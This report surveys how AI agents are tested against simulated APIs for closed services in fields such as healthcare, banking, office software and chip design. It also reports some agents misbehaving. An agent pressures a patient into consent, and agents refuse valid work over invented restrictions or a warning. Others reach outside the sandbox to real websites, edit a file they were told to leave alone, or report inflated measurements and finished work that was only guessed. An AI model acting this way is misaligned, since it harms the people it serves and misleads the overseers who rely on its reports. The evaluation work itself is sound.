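| Measure | What has to match | A mismatch in the scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The reply's field names, data types and nesting | The real reply has a field called `status`, but the virtual API calls it `result` |
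| Outcome | Whether the service accepts or refuses the call | The virtual API refuses the booking, although 10:00 is free |
| Values | The contents of the reply | Both confirm a booking, but the virtual API gives the time as 9:00 |
| State | The service's data after the call | Both confirm 10:00, but the virtual API never stores the booking |
| Agent score | The share of tasks that models complete | Models complete 60% of the tasks with the virtual API and 45% with the real system |

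The ordering of measures by strictness is only rough, because a simulator can pass a strict measure and fail a looser one. In EnvSimBench, Liu, Hui and colleagues had language models predict the behaviour of coded services, and scored replies and states separately. On calls that changed data, GPT-5.4 wrote exactly the right reply 75.7% of the time but got the new state right only 22.7% of the time. On calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the data alone every time, but only 15% of its replies matched, because it usually wrote the error message without the structure around it.

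On calls with three or more changes, four of the seven simulating models gave a perfect reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. A check that compares only replies would miss all of these errors.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) checks simulated replies for specific properties rather than exact matches, because unpredictable timestamps can prevent an exact match. If a command should fail, the simulated reply must contain a suitable error, and if an earlier call changed a record, a later one must return the changed version. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the models tested, 72.9.

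Agent scores matter most to evaluators, but they are the hardest to interpret. A virtual API that wrongly refuses some calls and wrongly accepts others could produce the right average score by chance. Trivial differences from the real API can also have large effects. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested its imitations of Slack and four Google applications for conformance, but they display a warning that authentication is disabled. GPT-5.4 refused to continue because of this warning in 39 attempts across 21 tasks, but carried on despite it in a different harness.

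If a test includes a simulated user, how realistic that user is also affects the score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulated users made tasks easier.

### What a simulator can work out from outside

Large applications often consist of many small services that call each other, so testing one of them requires stand-ins for the others. Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, used Claude Sonnet to simulate the missing services in 110 test scenarios from two public demonstration shops and an unpublished system written for the study. Ordinary programs made the calls, but the simulator's job is the same as when a language model makes them.

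Zhang scored each scenario at two levels. A scenario passes on *structure* if every simulated reply has the same status code, field names, types and nesting as the real one, so this level also covers most differences in outcome. It passes on *values* if the contents also match, apart from details that legitimately vary. A program decided the clear cases, two other language models judged the rest, and a person settled their disagreements.

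| Simulator | Structure | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet with the service's source code | 99% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet without the source code, but with one redacted reply for each operation | 77% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet without the source code | 33% | 18% |
| A program that inserts details from the request into recorded replies | 37% | 7% |
| Replay of recorded traffic | 11% | 0% |

One of the shops shows why recordings did so badly. Its payment service declines any charge above $100, but the recorded traffic contained no declined payments, so the replay program approved a charge of $100.01. When Claude had the source code, it declined the charge because the limit is written there.

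Replay did worse in these tests than it would in everyday use, because Zhang deliberately chose many scenarios with errors and boundary cases, and because the recorded traffic for the two shops included status codes but not the text of the replies.

A closed service is like the cases without source code, where a stronger model helped little. Zhang took 90 scenarios that Claude Sonnet had failed without the code and gave them to Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which between them passed only 11. When Sonnet got one redacted reply for each operation, it passed 56 of the other 79 on structure. The missing information was therefore a bigger obstacle than the model's ability, since no model can deduce from outside whether a shop's limit is $100 or $150.

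It is hard to tell from the study how well an outsider would do, because the simulator without source code could read the calling program and a summary of past traffic but had no documentation for the service. Good documentation describes the form of the replies, so an outsider who has it may do about as well as a simulator that was given one redacted reply.

Claude may have seen the code of both public shops in training. On the unpublished system, the simulator without source code matched the values in only 8% of scenarios. That system also had the hardest scenarios, so memorised code may not be the reason for the difference.

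Zhang also checked whether inaccuracies in the simulation changed the outcome of whole tests. An ordering program ran through eight tests twice, once with the real services and once with Claude simulating them from their source code, and the results matched in all eight. This is encouraging, but with only eight tests, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement extends down to 68%.

### Learning from recorded calls

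A team with an account can record replies, including those to calls that should fail. Wang and colleagues used their test accounts this way for MCP-Persona, which covers applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office suite Lark. They built the imitations in stages:

1. People wrote valid calls for each tool, making sure, for example, that an identifier belonged to something that existed. Software sent the calls to the live service and recorded the replies.
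2. A language model altered these calls so that they should fail. Some had an argument of the wrong type, lacked a required field or exceeded a permitted range, and others combined arguments that contradicted each other. These calls also went to the live service.
3. A second language model checked whether each of these replies was a proper error, and only verified calls went into the collection.
4. A language model read the collected calls and replies and wrote a Python program, with state, to imitate each tool.

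The invalid calls are important because documentation often leaves out constraints and how a service reports errors. If the programs had been based only on successful calls, there would have been no evidence of which calls the real service rejects.

Wang and colleagues then compared the imitation of Lark with the real Lark. They took 50 recorded calls to its 14 tools, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. Before each call, they rebuilt the data Lark had held when the call was recorded, so that the call wouldn't fail merely because the imitation lacked the user it referred to. A language model judged from the text of each reply whether the call had succeeded, since a real server may report success but include an error code further down in the reply.

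For comparison, they gave the same calls to a simulator that had only the documentation:

| | Code based on recordings | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Lark and the imitation both accept the call | 23 | 12 |
| Both refuse it | 24 | 17 |
| Lark accepts it, the imitation refuses it | 2 | 13 |
| Lark refuses it, the imitation accepts it | 1 | 8 |

The code's accuracy is (23 + 24) / 50, or 94%, with a 95% interval of about 84% to 98%. The simulator with only documentation got (12 + 17) / 50, or 58%, with an interval of about 44% to 71%. Half the calls should succeed, so guessing would be right about half the time, and 50 calls are too few to tell whether this simulator does better. Its most common mistake was refusing valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to restrictions it made up.

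There are three reasons to treat the 94% with some caution. The check covers only one of MCP-Persona's 12 personal applications. In describing the check, Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 50 calls separate from those the model read when it wrote the code. If they didn't, the figure partly measures how well the code reproduces examples the model had already seen. The check also compares outcomes and the text of replies, but not the data after each call.

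Small error rates can add up over a long task. The code wrongly refused 2 of 25 valid calls, or 8% (interval about 2% to 25%). If such errors occurred at random, a task with ten valid calls would avoid them only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). In practice they probably cluster in a few tools, which would make some tasks impossible and leave most unaffected.

None of the 13 models in the main comparison averaged above 50% on the finished test, which has 173 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 38.7% when a language model judged the steps of each task and 41.5% when the scoring used the actual results of the calls. GPT-5 got 37.0% and 41.5%. Scores were higher on some subsets; o4-mini, for example, got 53.8% on email. Newer models would probably do better.

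Wrong refusals could have lowered these scores a little, but the failures that Wang and colleagues describe were the models' mistakes. In one, a model passed a phone number to a tool that needed a user ID, although it could have looked up the ID with another tool. Lark's real interface would presumably have refused that call too.

### Imitating APIs that the simulator has never seen

In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model, MirrorAPI, to imitate APIs in general. It is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that takes an API's documentation and a request and generates the reply. The training data included 95,272 pairs of requests and replies from 7,437 APIs on RapidAPI, the marketplace that also supplied ToolBench. Most of the pairs they kept were successful calls, but around 10,000 had failed because of faulty parameters. GPT-4o wrote some additional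 pairs, using real ones as examples.

Guo and colleagues measured how similar its replies were to real ones with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that researchers developed for machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the word sequences in one text also occur in another:

```
BLEU = 100 × b × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)
```

Here *p1* is the share of single words in the simulated reply that also occur in the real one, *p2* is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. The factor *b* lowers the score if the simulated reply is shorter than the real one, and is 1 otherwise.

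BLEU measures overlap in wording, not correctness. Suppose a booking confirmation has eight different words, and the simulated version differs only in the sixth, which gives the wrong time. The precisions for sequences of one to four words, *p1* to *p4*, are then 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and the score is 59. If the same error occurs in the middle of a 40-word confirmation, the score is 93, although the time is still wrong.

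| Calls tested | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs seen in training | 74–86 | 10–15 |
| Successful calls to unseen APIs | 35.6 | 13.4 |
| Failed calls to unseen APIs | 89.9 | 10.7 |

For a closed service, the results on unseen APIs are the relevant ones, because nobody outside has recordings of the service to train on. On these APIs, MirrorAPI's score for successful calls falls by more than half. Error messages are much easier to predict, probably because many APIs on the marketplace use the same few phrases.

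A real closed service could be even harder to simulate. The unseen APIs came from the same marketplace as the training data and had public documentation. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to remove pairs in which the real reply didn't fit the documentation. This probably made the test easier, since an outsider is most likely to make mistakes where behaviour is badly documented.

An API may return news headlines or prices that no simulator could know, and a different headline in the right format still lowers BLEU, so the low score doesn't mean that two thirds of the replies were wrong. On successful calls to unseen APIs, a comparison of meaning instead of wording gave MirrorAPI 69.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o 63.1, a much smaller gap.

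Recordings had a similar effect for Lark. Wang and colleagues' code had a BLEU score of 74 against Lark's real replies, compared with 23 for the simulator that had only documentation. MirrorAPI also benefited from recordings of the specific APIs it had to imitate. Its score on 200 recorded calls from StableToolBench rose from 27.1 to 84.9 after further training on about 110,000 other calls from the same source.

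Guo and colleagues then tested whether the choice of simulator changed agent scores. They had GPT-4o write queries that needed two to five APIs each, and kept the 158 for which the live APIs worked. Three models attempted the queries with the live APIs, with APIs simulated by MirrorAPI, and with APIs simulated by GPT-4o. The models scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the live APIs, but markedly lower with GPT-4o.

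This is some of the most direct evidence that a simulator can preserve agent scores, but it has three weaknesses:

- **Familiar APIs:** The queries drew on all the available APIs, and MirrorAPI had trained on nearly all of those that Guo and colleagues collected. The agreement therefore says little about unseen ones.
- **Lenient scoring:** One of the two scores measured whether an answer was complete. The instructions behind it were to assume that the information was accurate unless it contained a severe error. An answer built on invented prices could score as well as one built on real prices.
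- **Sample size:** With 158 queries, chance alone could shift the difference between two pass rates by up to about 11 points, if one treats the attempts as independent. A moderate effect of simulation could go unnoticed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a related check on Gecko, their simulator that keeps a written summary of the state. They had a language model judge from records of attempts which ones had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts when the replies came from the Berkeley leaderboard's working tools, and 91.3% when they came from Gecko. It caught 87.5% of the failed attempts in both cases. The working tools are themselves coded imitations, so this compares one virtual API with another.

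### Replaying calls that are known to be correct

The highest agreement comes from a coded simulator whose authors could use the real services. In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) based 650 tasks on automated workflows from Workato, a company that connects business applications. Each task has several variants with different inputs and conditions, 3,220 in total. The researchers ran the original workflows on real services, such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, recorded every call and result, and then fed the recorded calls to their simulator one at a time.

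The simulator matched the real services on tool execution in 97.2% of cases, meaning the calls ran in the expected order without an unexpected failure. If the replay covered every variant, about 90 variants didn't match on this measure. The simulator made the right changes to the data in 99.3% of cases, which is more impressive because simulators based on language models do worst on such changes. The 99.97% agreement on required arguments is weak evidence of accuracy, since the arguments came from the recordings.

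Part of the high agreement comes from how Liu, Huang and colleagues selected the variants. Before the replay, they ran the original workflow for each variant in the simulator and replaced any that didn't behave as intended. Only about 38.5% passed in the first round. Many of the failures were probably faults in the variants, but the process would also have removed variants the simulator couldn't handle.

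More importantly, replaying correct calls doesn't test how the simulator responds to incorrect ones. In the hospital example, a replay would show that both systems accept the booking at 10:00, but not whether both refuse one at 9:00, when the scanner is busy, or what they do with a misspelled scanner name or a past date. Replaying also leaves out correct calls that the original workflow didn't use, such as an extra search to confirm that a booking went through. Some of AgentOrch's variants include a failure, but the test's developers triggered it deliberately, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would detect a faulty call.

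Language models often depart from the prescribed workflow, and the simulator then answers calls that nobody has compared with the real service. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, scored 68.4% for following the workflow and producing the right changes. Liu, Huang and colleagues never ran the models' own calls on live services, because the models would have sent real messages and changed real records.

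A test account would avoid most of that danger. The evaluator could randomly sample the calls that models made in the simulator, recreate the state before each one in the test account, and send the calls to the real service. The sample would contain a representative mix of good, bad and unexpected calls.

### Checking fidelity without access

All these comparisons depended on real replies or on the code that produces them. The main difficulty with closed services is that outsiders have neither. The results above suggest that simulations based only on documentation will have many mismatches with the real API, and that a better model won't fix most of them.

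A team can roughly estimate how closely a simulated API will match a closed one by first simulating an open service in the same field. For a closed weather archive, the team could imitate an open archive using only its documentation, then count the mismatches with the real one. This count would probably understate the mismatches for the closed archive, which may be older and less consistent.

**Expert review** is often the easiest check to arrange. A radiographer who books scans every day knows that an emergency patient can take someone else's slot, even if this isn't in any public document. But reviewers may approve replies just because they look plausible. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well simulated replies followed the documentation and the request. For successful calls to unseen APIs, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 7.7 out of 10 and MirrorAPI scored 6.9, but MirrorAPI's replies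 were much closer to the real ones, with a BLEU score of 35.6 against 19.2.

It is better for experts to predict the real API's reply before they see the simulated one. The evaluator could describe 30 situations, including several in which the request should fail, and have two radiographers separately write down what the hospital's system would do. Where they agree with each other but not with the virtual API, the virtual API is probably wrong. This works best for common situations and visible behaviour, because few radiographers will know what happens when a program requests 367 days of results, or which error code it receives.

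In Zhang's study, giving the simulator one recorded, redacted reply for each operation more than doubled its agreement with the real API on both structure and values. The owner of a closed service could supply such examples without revealing anyone's data. Wang and colleagues' approach suggests that refused calls would be useful too, because they show rules that the documentation leaves out.

If the owner redacts the recordings by blanking out every value, the evaluator can compare only structure and outcomes. If the owner instead replaces each real patient number with its own invented number and uses that number throughout, the evaluator can also check whether a booking made in one call appears in the next.

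The evaluator should use some recordings of the real API to build the virtual one and keep the rest to test it. A small test set can reveal a bad imitation, but a perfect score on it doesn't prove the imitation is good. If *n* randomly chosen test recordings all match, the true share of mismatches could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 10% for 30 recordings.

**An insider can run the comparison** and release only the totals. The outside team would supply the virtual API and a program that compares its replies with the real system's. The hospital would run both on a private test copy of its system, so it wouldn't have to share any records, specifications or error messages. AgentOrch comes fairly close to this arrangement. Six of its nine authors work at Workato, and they publish percentages from a comparison that most outsiders couldn't make.

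Even those with access to the real APIs don't always compare their simulations with them. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes a language model that simulates 281 tools from a company's own catalogue, guided by the real specifications and records of past calls. Such material makes a simulator more realistic but doesn't measure how closely it matches the real tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which covers a company's pre-release tests of customer service agents, states that its simulated tools leave the real backend's behaviour, stored data and side effects untested. *MultiVerse* (2026), a public test, compared only its Google Calendar simulation with recordings from live accounts.

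*Screen Before You Serve* also reports that the specifications, examples and login arrangements needed continual adjustment to keep matching the real ones. Fidelity measurements therefore need a date, and the insider should repeat them when the service changes.

A single percentage can mislead, as it can for an LLM judge, because a virtual API that accepts every call will look accurate if most of the sampled calls are valid. The insider should publish the four counts that Wang and colleagues give for Lark, separately for calls that read data and calls that change it. Readers also need to know who chose the calls and whether the virtual API's developers had seen them.

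The hospital could also have a few models attempt the same tasks with the virtual API and with its private test copy, and publish both success rates for each model. This would directly measure how much agent scores differ and show whether the models rank in the same order with the virtual API as with the real system, which is often all that someone choosing a model needs to know.

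## What have tests in restricted fields found?

Evaluators have built virtual APIs for health insurance, banking and office work, where real records and accounts are private. In chip design, some researchers have instead connected models to the real, licensed software. The tasks and scoring differ between fields, so a higher score in one doesn't mean models are better at that kind of work.

### Health insurance and patient care

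In the United States, a hospital often needs an insurer's approval before it gives a treatment. Staff on both sides spend a lot of time on these requests, so people increasingly propose using language models to handle them. But testing the models on the real systems would expose patients' records, and a mistaken submission could delay treatment.

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench), therefore built a simulator of 20 healthcare applications. Their 75 tasks cover three jobs, with 25 tasks for each:

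- **Requesting approval:** The model works for the hospital. It collects the medical evidence, submits the request and deals with the insurer's reply.
- **Reviewing requests:** The model works for the insurer. It checks a request against the rules, passes it from nurse to doctor as needed, and issues a decision.
- **Managing care:** The model acts as a nurse who reads a patient's record, talks to the patient and writes a care plan.

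The simulator is a service written in about 115,000 lines of Python that keeps state between calls. A case can have any of 29 statuses, and the code allows only certain changes between them. One call can affect several applications. For instance, when the hospital submits a request, a new case appears in the insurer's software, and the simulator may assign a reviewer or send a letter. The model can't undo a submission. It has 87 tools, which Chen and colleagues chose to match what staff can do on screen.

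The rules are in a handbook of 1,290 documents, which the team developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. An earlier test, *MedAgentBench* (2025), simulated an electronic health record system. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, it has API tools, but most of its tasks are shorter, and it lacks the large body of rules and the handoffs between jobs.

Claude Opus 4.7 drafted candidate cases. An annotator then worked through each one on the simulator's screens, and at least one practising healthcare worker and five of the researchers reviewed the result. These reviews are good evidence that the cases are realistic, but they don't measure how closely the simulator behaves like a real insurer's system.

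Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. An attempt passed only if it satisfied both the programmed checks and an LLM judge. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, passed 28.0% of its attempts (95% interval about 20% to 37%). It passed all three attempts on 18.7% of the tasks.

| Attempts passed | Requesting approval | Reviewing requests | Managing care | Overall |
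|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% |

All the models tested are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models would probably score higher. It is also unclear how far 28.0% is below human performance, because Chen and colleagues have not yet measured how often trained staff succeed on the full set of tasks. The tasks are possible, since an annotator completed each one while creating it.

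Opus 4.6's lead may be partly due to the judge, which was another Claude model. When GLM-5.2 judged the same attempts, Opus 4.6's score fell to 21.8% while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%, which shrank the gap from seven points to less than one. A healthcare worker who checked nine of Opus 4.6's attempts agreed with the Claude judge on eight, but nine attempts are too few to tell which judge is more accurate.

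The models rarely failed because of a bad tool call. Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical or procedural judgement | 35.4% |
| Never took a required final step | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, went in circles, stopped early or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Misread a rule | 13.2% |
| Error in using a tool | 10.7% |
| Fault in the harness | 1.0% |
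| Hallucination | 0.8% |

Weak models contribute more failures to these totals than strong ones, so the breakdown for the best model may differ. Most of the tool errors came from one harness, in which a single malformed call could end the attempt. Nearly half of the failures in the third row happened because the attempt reached the 30-minute limit.

In 337 attempts, the model asked a patient to join a care programme, was refused, and kept rewording and enlarging the offer until the patient agreed. A test that looked only at the final record could easily miss this failure, because the simulator recorded consent even though the model had obtained it by pressure.

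The handbook helped with some jobs and hindered others. GPT-5.5's score for reviewing requests fell from 32.0% to 17.3% when Chen and colleagues removed the part about the insurer's and hospital's procedures. Removing the medical policies hardly changed the score. When requesting approval, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with neither part than with just one. Chen and colleagues explain that with one part it kept checking and then refused to submit, whereas without a handbook it submitted and often passed. This suggests that some of these tasks depend less on the rules than intended.

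Results were much worse on longer tests. When GPT-5.5 played both the hospital and the insurer, it completed none of 23 tasks, compared with 30.4% when it played only the hospital. A large drop was likely anyway because it had to get both sides right, and at its usual success rates only about one attempt in ten would pass.

Chen and colleagues also gave two models all 25 tasks for one job in a single session. Their average success rate fell from about 23% to 3.8%. The models opened many cases at once, saved partial work and left most of them unfinished. Neither submitted any requests for approval, yet both scored 8% on that job (2 of 25). This may be because two of the cases need no submission, so a model can pass them by leaving them alone.

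### Banking and telecoms

Banks can't let researchers experiment on customers' accounts. τ³-bench, a set of customer service tests from the company Sierra Research, includes 97 banking tasks with invented APIs. The model has to search 698 documents containing the bank's procedures to find out which operations exist. A language model plays the customer and reveals private details only when asked.

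*MultiVerse* reports that two banking experts reviewed 194 of the conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that affected the task. That is about 2%, not counting smaller mistakes. An earlier version of the simulated customer made errors of any size in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. In telecom tasks, where the developers restricted what the customer could do, the figure was 16%. The reviews show that developers can make a simulated customer fairly reliable, but they did not test whether a real bank's software would behave like the invented APIs.

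### Office and consumer accounts

Anyone can open a Gmail or Slack account, but repeating a task hundreds of times on such services is difficult. The researcher needs linked accounts on several services, filled with the right messages and records, and has to restore them after every attempt. Providers' defences against fake accounts make this harder, and an email address used in a task may already belong to someone else.

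MultiVerse, whose developers are mostly at Google, gives these reasons for imitating 35 services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Spotify. A contractor's engineers wrote the services' 809 tools from documentation, with help from coding agents. The tools pass all of the roughly 33,000 automatic tests, which run 88% of the code. Another contractor also looked for faults. This work shows that the tools largely follow the documentation, but it doesn't show that they match the real services.

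The developers matched only one of the 35 services, Google Calendar, to recordings from live accounts. It has 32 of the 809 tools, or 4%. For the other 34 services, they state that they "did not compare the services end to end with the real APIs".

The developers list what each imitation leaves out. The imitation Google Docs, for example, handles 5 of 40 types of edit, and the imitation Google Sheets stores formulas without calculating them. No task needs a missing operation, but refunds through the imitation of Stripe, a payment service, always succeed immediately, so the test can't show whether a model would check on a pending refund. The imitations also have no outages or usage limits.

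The test gives services invented names, such as "gridwell_mail" for Gmail and "zira" for Jira, but leaves the tools' parameters unchanged. A pilot with three older models found no statistically significant change in success after the renaming. Renaming may still have a small effect, and a model that knows Gmail's API could recognise it from the parameters alone.

#### How the tasks and scoring work

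About 300 annotators wrote the tasks, and about 60 reviewers at another company checked them. The developers released 396 tasks and keep another 400 hidden so future models can't train on them. Half of the released tasks add instructions about how to act, such as checking a spreadsheet after editing it, and half require information that only the user has, which a simulated user supplies if the model asks. In a typical task, the model can use about 150 tools from six services, and the reference solution takes 17 tool calls.

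Annotators kept a task only if a model chosen at random from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed it, so the tasks are harder than ordinary office requests. This selection may also put those three models at a disadvantage against newer ones.

Each attempt has to pass every verifier that applies to it:

| Verifier | What it checks | Agreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Required facts about the final data, such as whether the model sent exactly one reply | Not part of the same audit |
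| LLM judge of the data | Whether the model's changes are equivalent to the reference changes, with nothing else altered | 97.5% of 200 attempts |
| LLM judge of the answer | Whether the closing message says what it should | 92% of 100 attempts |
| LLM judge of the instructions | Whether the model followed each extra instruction | 100% of 100 attempts |

The reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation before giving their own verdicts, which may have raised the agreement. The answer judge was too lenient, passing 6 of the 38 answers that reviewers rejected. Correcting the judges would have changed the outcome of only 8 of the 200 attempts in the audited sample and lowered the success rate from 44% to 42%.

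The program had the opposite fault and at first wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts. For example, one check accepted an email that gave a time as "7:30" but rejected one that gave it as "19:30". The developers found such cases by looking at attempts on which the program and the judge of the data disagreed, then corrected the checks.

#### Acting without the missing information

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 70.0% of its attempts in the OpenHands harness. The best model with openly available weights, Kimi K3, passed 52.4% in its best harness. Across all twelve models and five harnesses, the average success rate was 49.2%, but models passed all three runs on only 32.9% of tasks.

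In tasks that required information from the user but had no extra instructions, 29.5% of attempts ended without a reply from the user. In one task, a bakery customer has added bread rolls and croissants to her order, but the request doesn't include the quantities. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded one of each without asking. In another attempt with a different harness, it asked, learned that she wanted 6 rolls and 24 croissants, and recorded the order correctly.

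Attempts succeeded 50.5% of the time when the simulated user replied and 4.7% of the time when it didn't. The successes without a reply usually came from a guess or a default that happened to be right. The simulated user doesn't seem to have caused the problem by failing to answer, since none of the attempts in a sample of 100 without a reply had clearly asked for the missing information.

The models differed widely in how often they got a reply from the user: GPT-6 Astra did in 96.2% of its attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. But a reply doesn't prove that the model asked the right question. In 30 of its conversations, Claude Fable 5 asked for the missing information in its first message 22 times. In some of the other first messages, it said it had finished the work after guessing.

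The 29.5% figure shows that models often act on a guess even when instructed to ask for information that the applications don't contain. It isn't an estimate of how often models fail to ask in everyday use, because annotators designed these tasks to make asking the difficult part and kept the ones that a reference model failed.

Among failed attempts at tasks with extra instructions, 30.6% reached the right result but broke an instruction. GLM 5.2, for example, found the right album and sent its link to the right group chat. It failed because it then described what it had done, although it had been told to confirm completion in one sentence and not summarise. How serious this failure is depends on why the user wanted a short answer.

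#### Differences between harnesses

Every model ran in five harnesses, a bare simple loop and four that people use in practice (Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenClaw). The average score across those four differed from the simple loop's by only 0.05 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed very little.

Particular models showed large effects that are not visible in the average. On tasks that required asking the user, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both effects appeared in all three runs. Someone choosing a harness should therefore test it with the model they plan to use.

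One reason may be that the OpenClaw harness's prompt instructs the model to search thoroughly before asking the user anything. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 calls in OpenClaw looking for information that only the user had, whereas in the bare harness it asked the user. Claude Fable 5 likewise did better in OpenClaw on tasks it could finish alone, but worse on those that required asking.

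Differences between harnesses on individual tasks are mostly noise. When the same model attempted the same task in the bare harness and in another one, the outcomes differed 24.7% of the time, compared with 21.7% when it repeated the task in the same harness.

These results also don't show how well the harnesses work as people normally install them, because the developers repaired faults and removed abilities such as running programs and browsing the web. They removed these abilities because some models used them to look for real emails instead of calling the simulated tools. Before the removal was complete, one model solved a task by uploading an image to a public image-sharing website, and the verifiers passed the attempt.

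### Chip design: testing inside the restricted system

A virtual API is a poor substitute for circuit simulation software, because the correct reply to a call depends on detailed physics and on the chip factory's secret data. Researchers in this field have kept the real software and restricted either what the model sees or where it runs.

#### Filtering what the model sees

With their filter, SABLE, Li and Kim let models on outside companies' computers adjust circuits in licensed software from the company Cadence, using a factory's confidential 16-nanometre process. The model first gets a description of the circuit with the factory's names replaced. It then proposes values for the adjustable parts, in a form like this (the variable names are invented):

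```json
{"design_vars": {"bias_current": "500u", "tail_fins": "16"}}
```

A program on the researchers' computer checks that the model is allowed to change these values, enters them in the Cadence software and runs a simulation. It returns measurements such as frequency and gain, and a short list of permitted readings for each transistor. The program also determines whether the circuit meets its specification, so the model can't pass by claiming success.

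Eleven models tried to tune two circuits, a 20 GHz oscillator and an amplifier, with up to 15 rounds for each. Each circuit had to work under three combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and supply voltage. Seven models succeeded with the oscillator and four with the amplifier.

The amplifier was harder because its requirements conflict. Claude Opus 4.8's amplifier had plenty of gain but was unstable and would have oscillated. Li and Kim describe GPT-5.4 mini's failure the same way, although its reported gain of 41 dB was also below the required 45 dB. Two other failures were unrelated to circuit design. MiniMax M3 repeatedly left required fields out of its replies, and MiniMax M2.7's connection failed during the oscillator task.

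Each model attempted each task only once, so the results are weak evidence about which model is better. The oscillator results also partly reflect a helper program, which suggested what the models could change when certain measurements were out of range. In a small trial on a simpler version of the task, another model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, passed with the suggestions and failed without them.

Filtering can make a test easier by accident. In the same trial, Li and Kim switched off the measurements of how the oscillator's frequency changes with its control voltage. The run then reported a pass after two rounds instead of three, because the software had silently stopped checking that part of the specification.

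Li and Kim also tried to make the filter leak secrets. Eight fixed attacks, two readings of the real circuits and ten sessions with an attacking language model all failed. With only ten sessions, the true rate of leaks in such sessions could still be up to about 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The researchers acknowledge that a provider could combine many permitted readings to infer some of the factory's data.

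#### Running the model locally

In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) avoided this risk by running two open-weight models on a university's own servers, so nothing left its network. The models could use commercial design software directly, with a factory's confidential 65-nanometre process. A separate program reran the simulations and checks on everything the models submitted. Yoshioka first tested this program on correct solutions, empty submissions and submissions with deliberate faults.

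| Task | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw an amplifier circuit from a table of sizes | Pass | Pass |
| Find the right bias voltage and measure the amplifier | Pass | Pass |
| Lay out a simple logic gate | Pass | Fail |
| Repair a layout with four hidden faults | Pass | Fail |
| Design an amplifier from a specification | Pass | Fail |
| Find three hidden faults in a voltage regulator from its symptoms | Fail | Fail |

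Kimi K3 ran out of time on the last task. In one run, MiniMax M3 changed a file it was supposed to leave alone. In the amplifier design task, it reported measurements that disagreed with the checking program's results. Six tasks can show that a model is able to do some of this work, but not how reliably.

Yoshioka used the strongest commercial models only with an open process, whose data anyone may send to them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, took 18.9 hours to turn a specification and a cleaned-up older design into a finished layout for an analogue-to-digital converter. During that work, it reported a signal quality of 67.0 dB, but a proper analysis of the wiring gave 57.7 dB. The projects on the open process were larger than the six tasks, so they don't show how much better the commercial models are. Running all the models on the six tasks with the open process would show that.

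#### What the real software gains and costs

When a test uses real design software, evaluators don't have to check how closely an imitation matches it. The software's results include interactions that an outsider wouldn't think to program, such as an amplifier becoming less stable as its gain increases. A design that works in the software may still fail as a finished chip, because the software only simulates the physics.

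The drawback is that few people can repeat the tests. Li and Kim publish their code and filtered records, but rerunning the test requires a Cadence licence and a process of one's own, and the results would differ with another process. Yoshioka doesn't name the 65-nanometre process and plans to release the tasks without the parts that depend on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the chip layout test in *PDAGENT-BENCH* to work with both commercial and open tools, and they plan to publish a version that uses open software and an open process. Others will be able to run that version, but it can't confirm results from the commercial tools.

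Testing in restricted fields also limits the choice of models. Local testing excludes the strongest commercial models because their developers don't release the weights. Filtering allows those models but restricts what they can do. SABLE's models could change 8 numbers in the oscillator and 19 in the amplifier, but couldn't redraw the circuit. Unlike downloaded models, commercial models can also change or become unavailable between runs. Li and Kim saw one model's result change within five days because of problems with the provider's service.

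A hospital could use either method with a private test copy of its own system. Filtering would be harder than in chip design because doctors' notes are mostly free text. Li and Kim rely mainly on short lists of permitted fields, and they admit that their free-text filter can miss a name it doesn't recognise. The hospital could avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

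## Do the scores predict how a model will do in deployment?

Suppose a model completes 70% of the tasks in a virtual copy of a hospital's booking system. Someone deciding whether to connect it to the real system could draw four conclusions from that score. Each depends on a different similarity between the test and the hospital:

| Prediction | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The model can form correct calls | The real API accepts the same arguments and gives them the same meaning |
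| The model is better than one that scored 60% | Moving to the real system changes both models' success rates by similar amounts |
| The model will complete about 70% of real requests | The requests, users, replies and standard of success all resemble those in the test |
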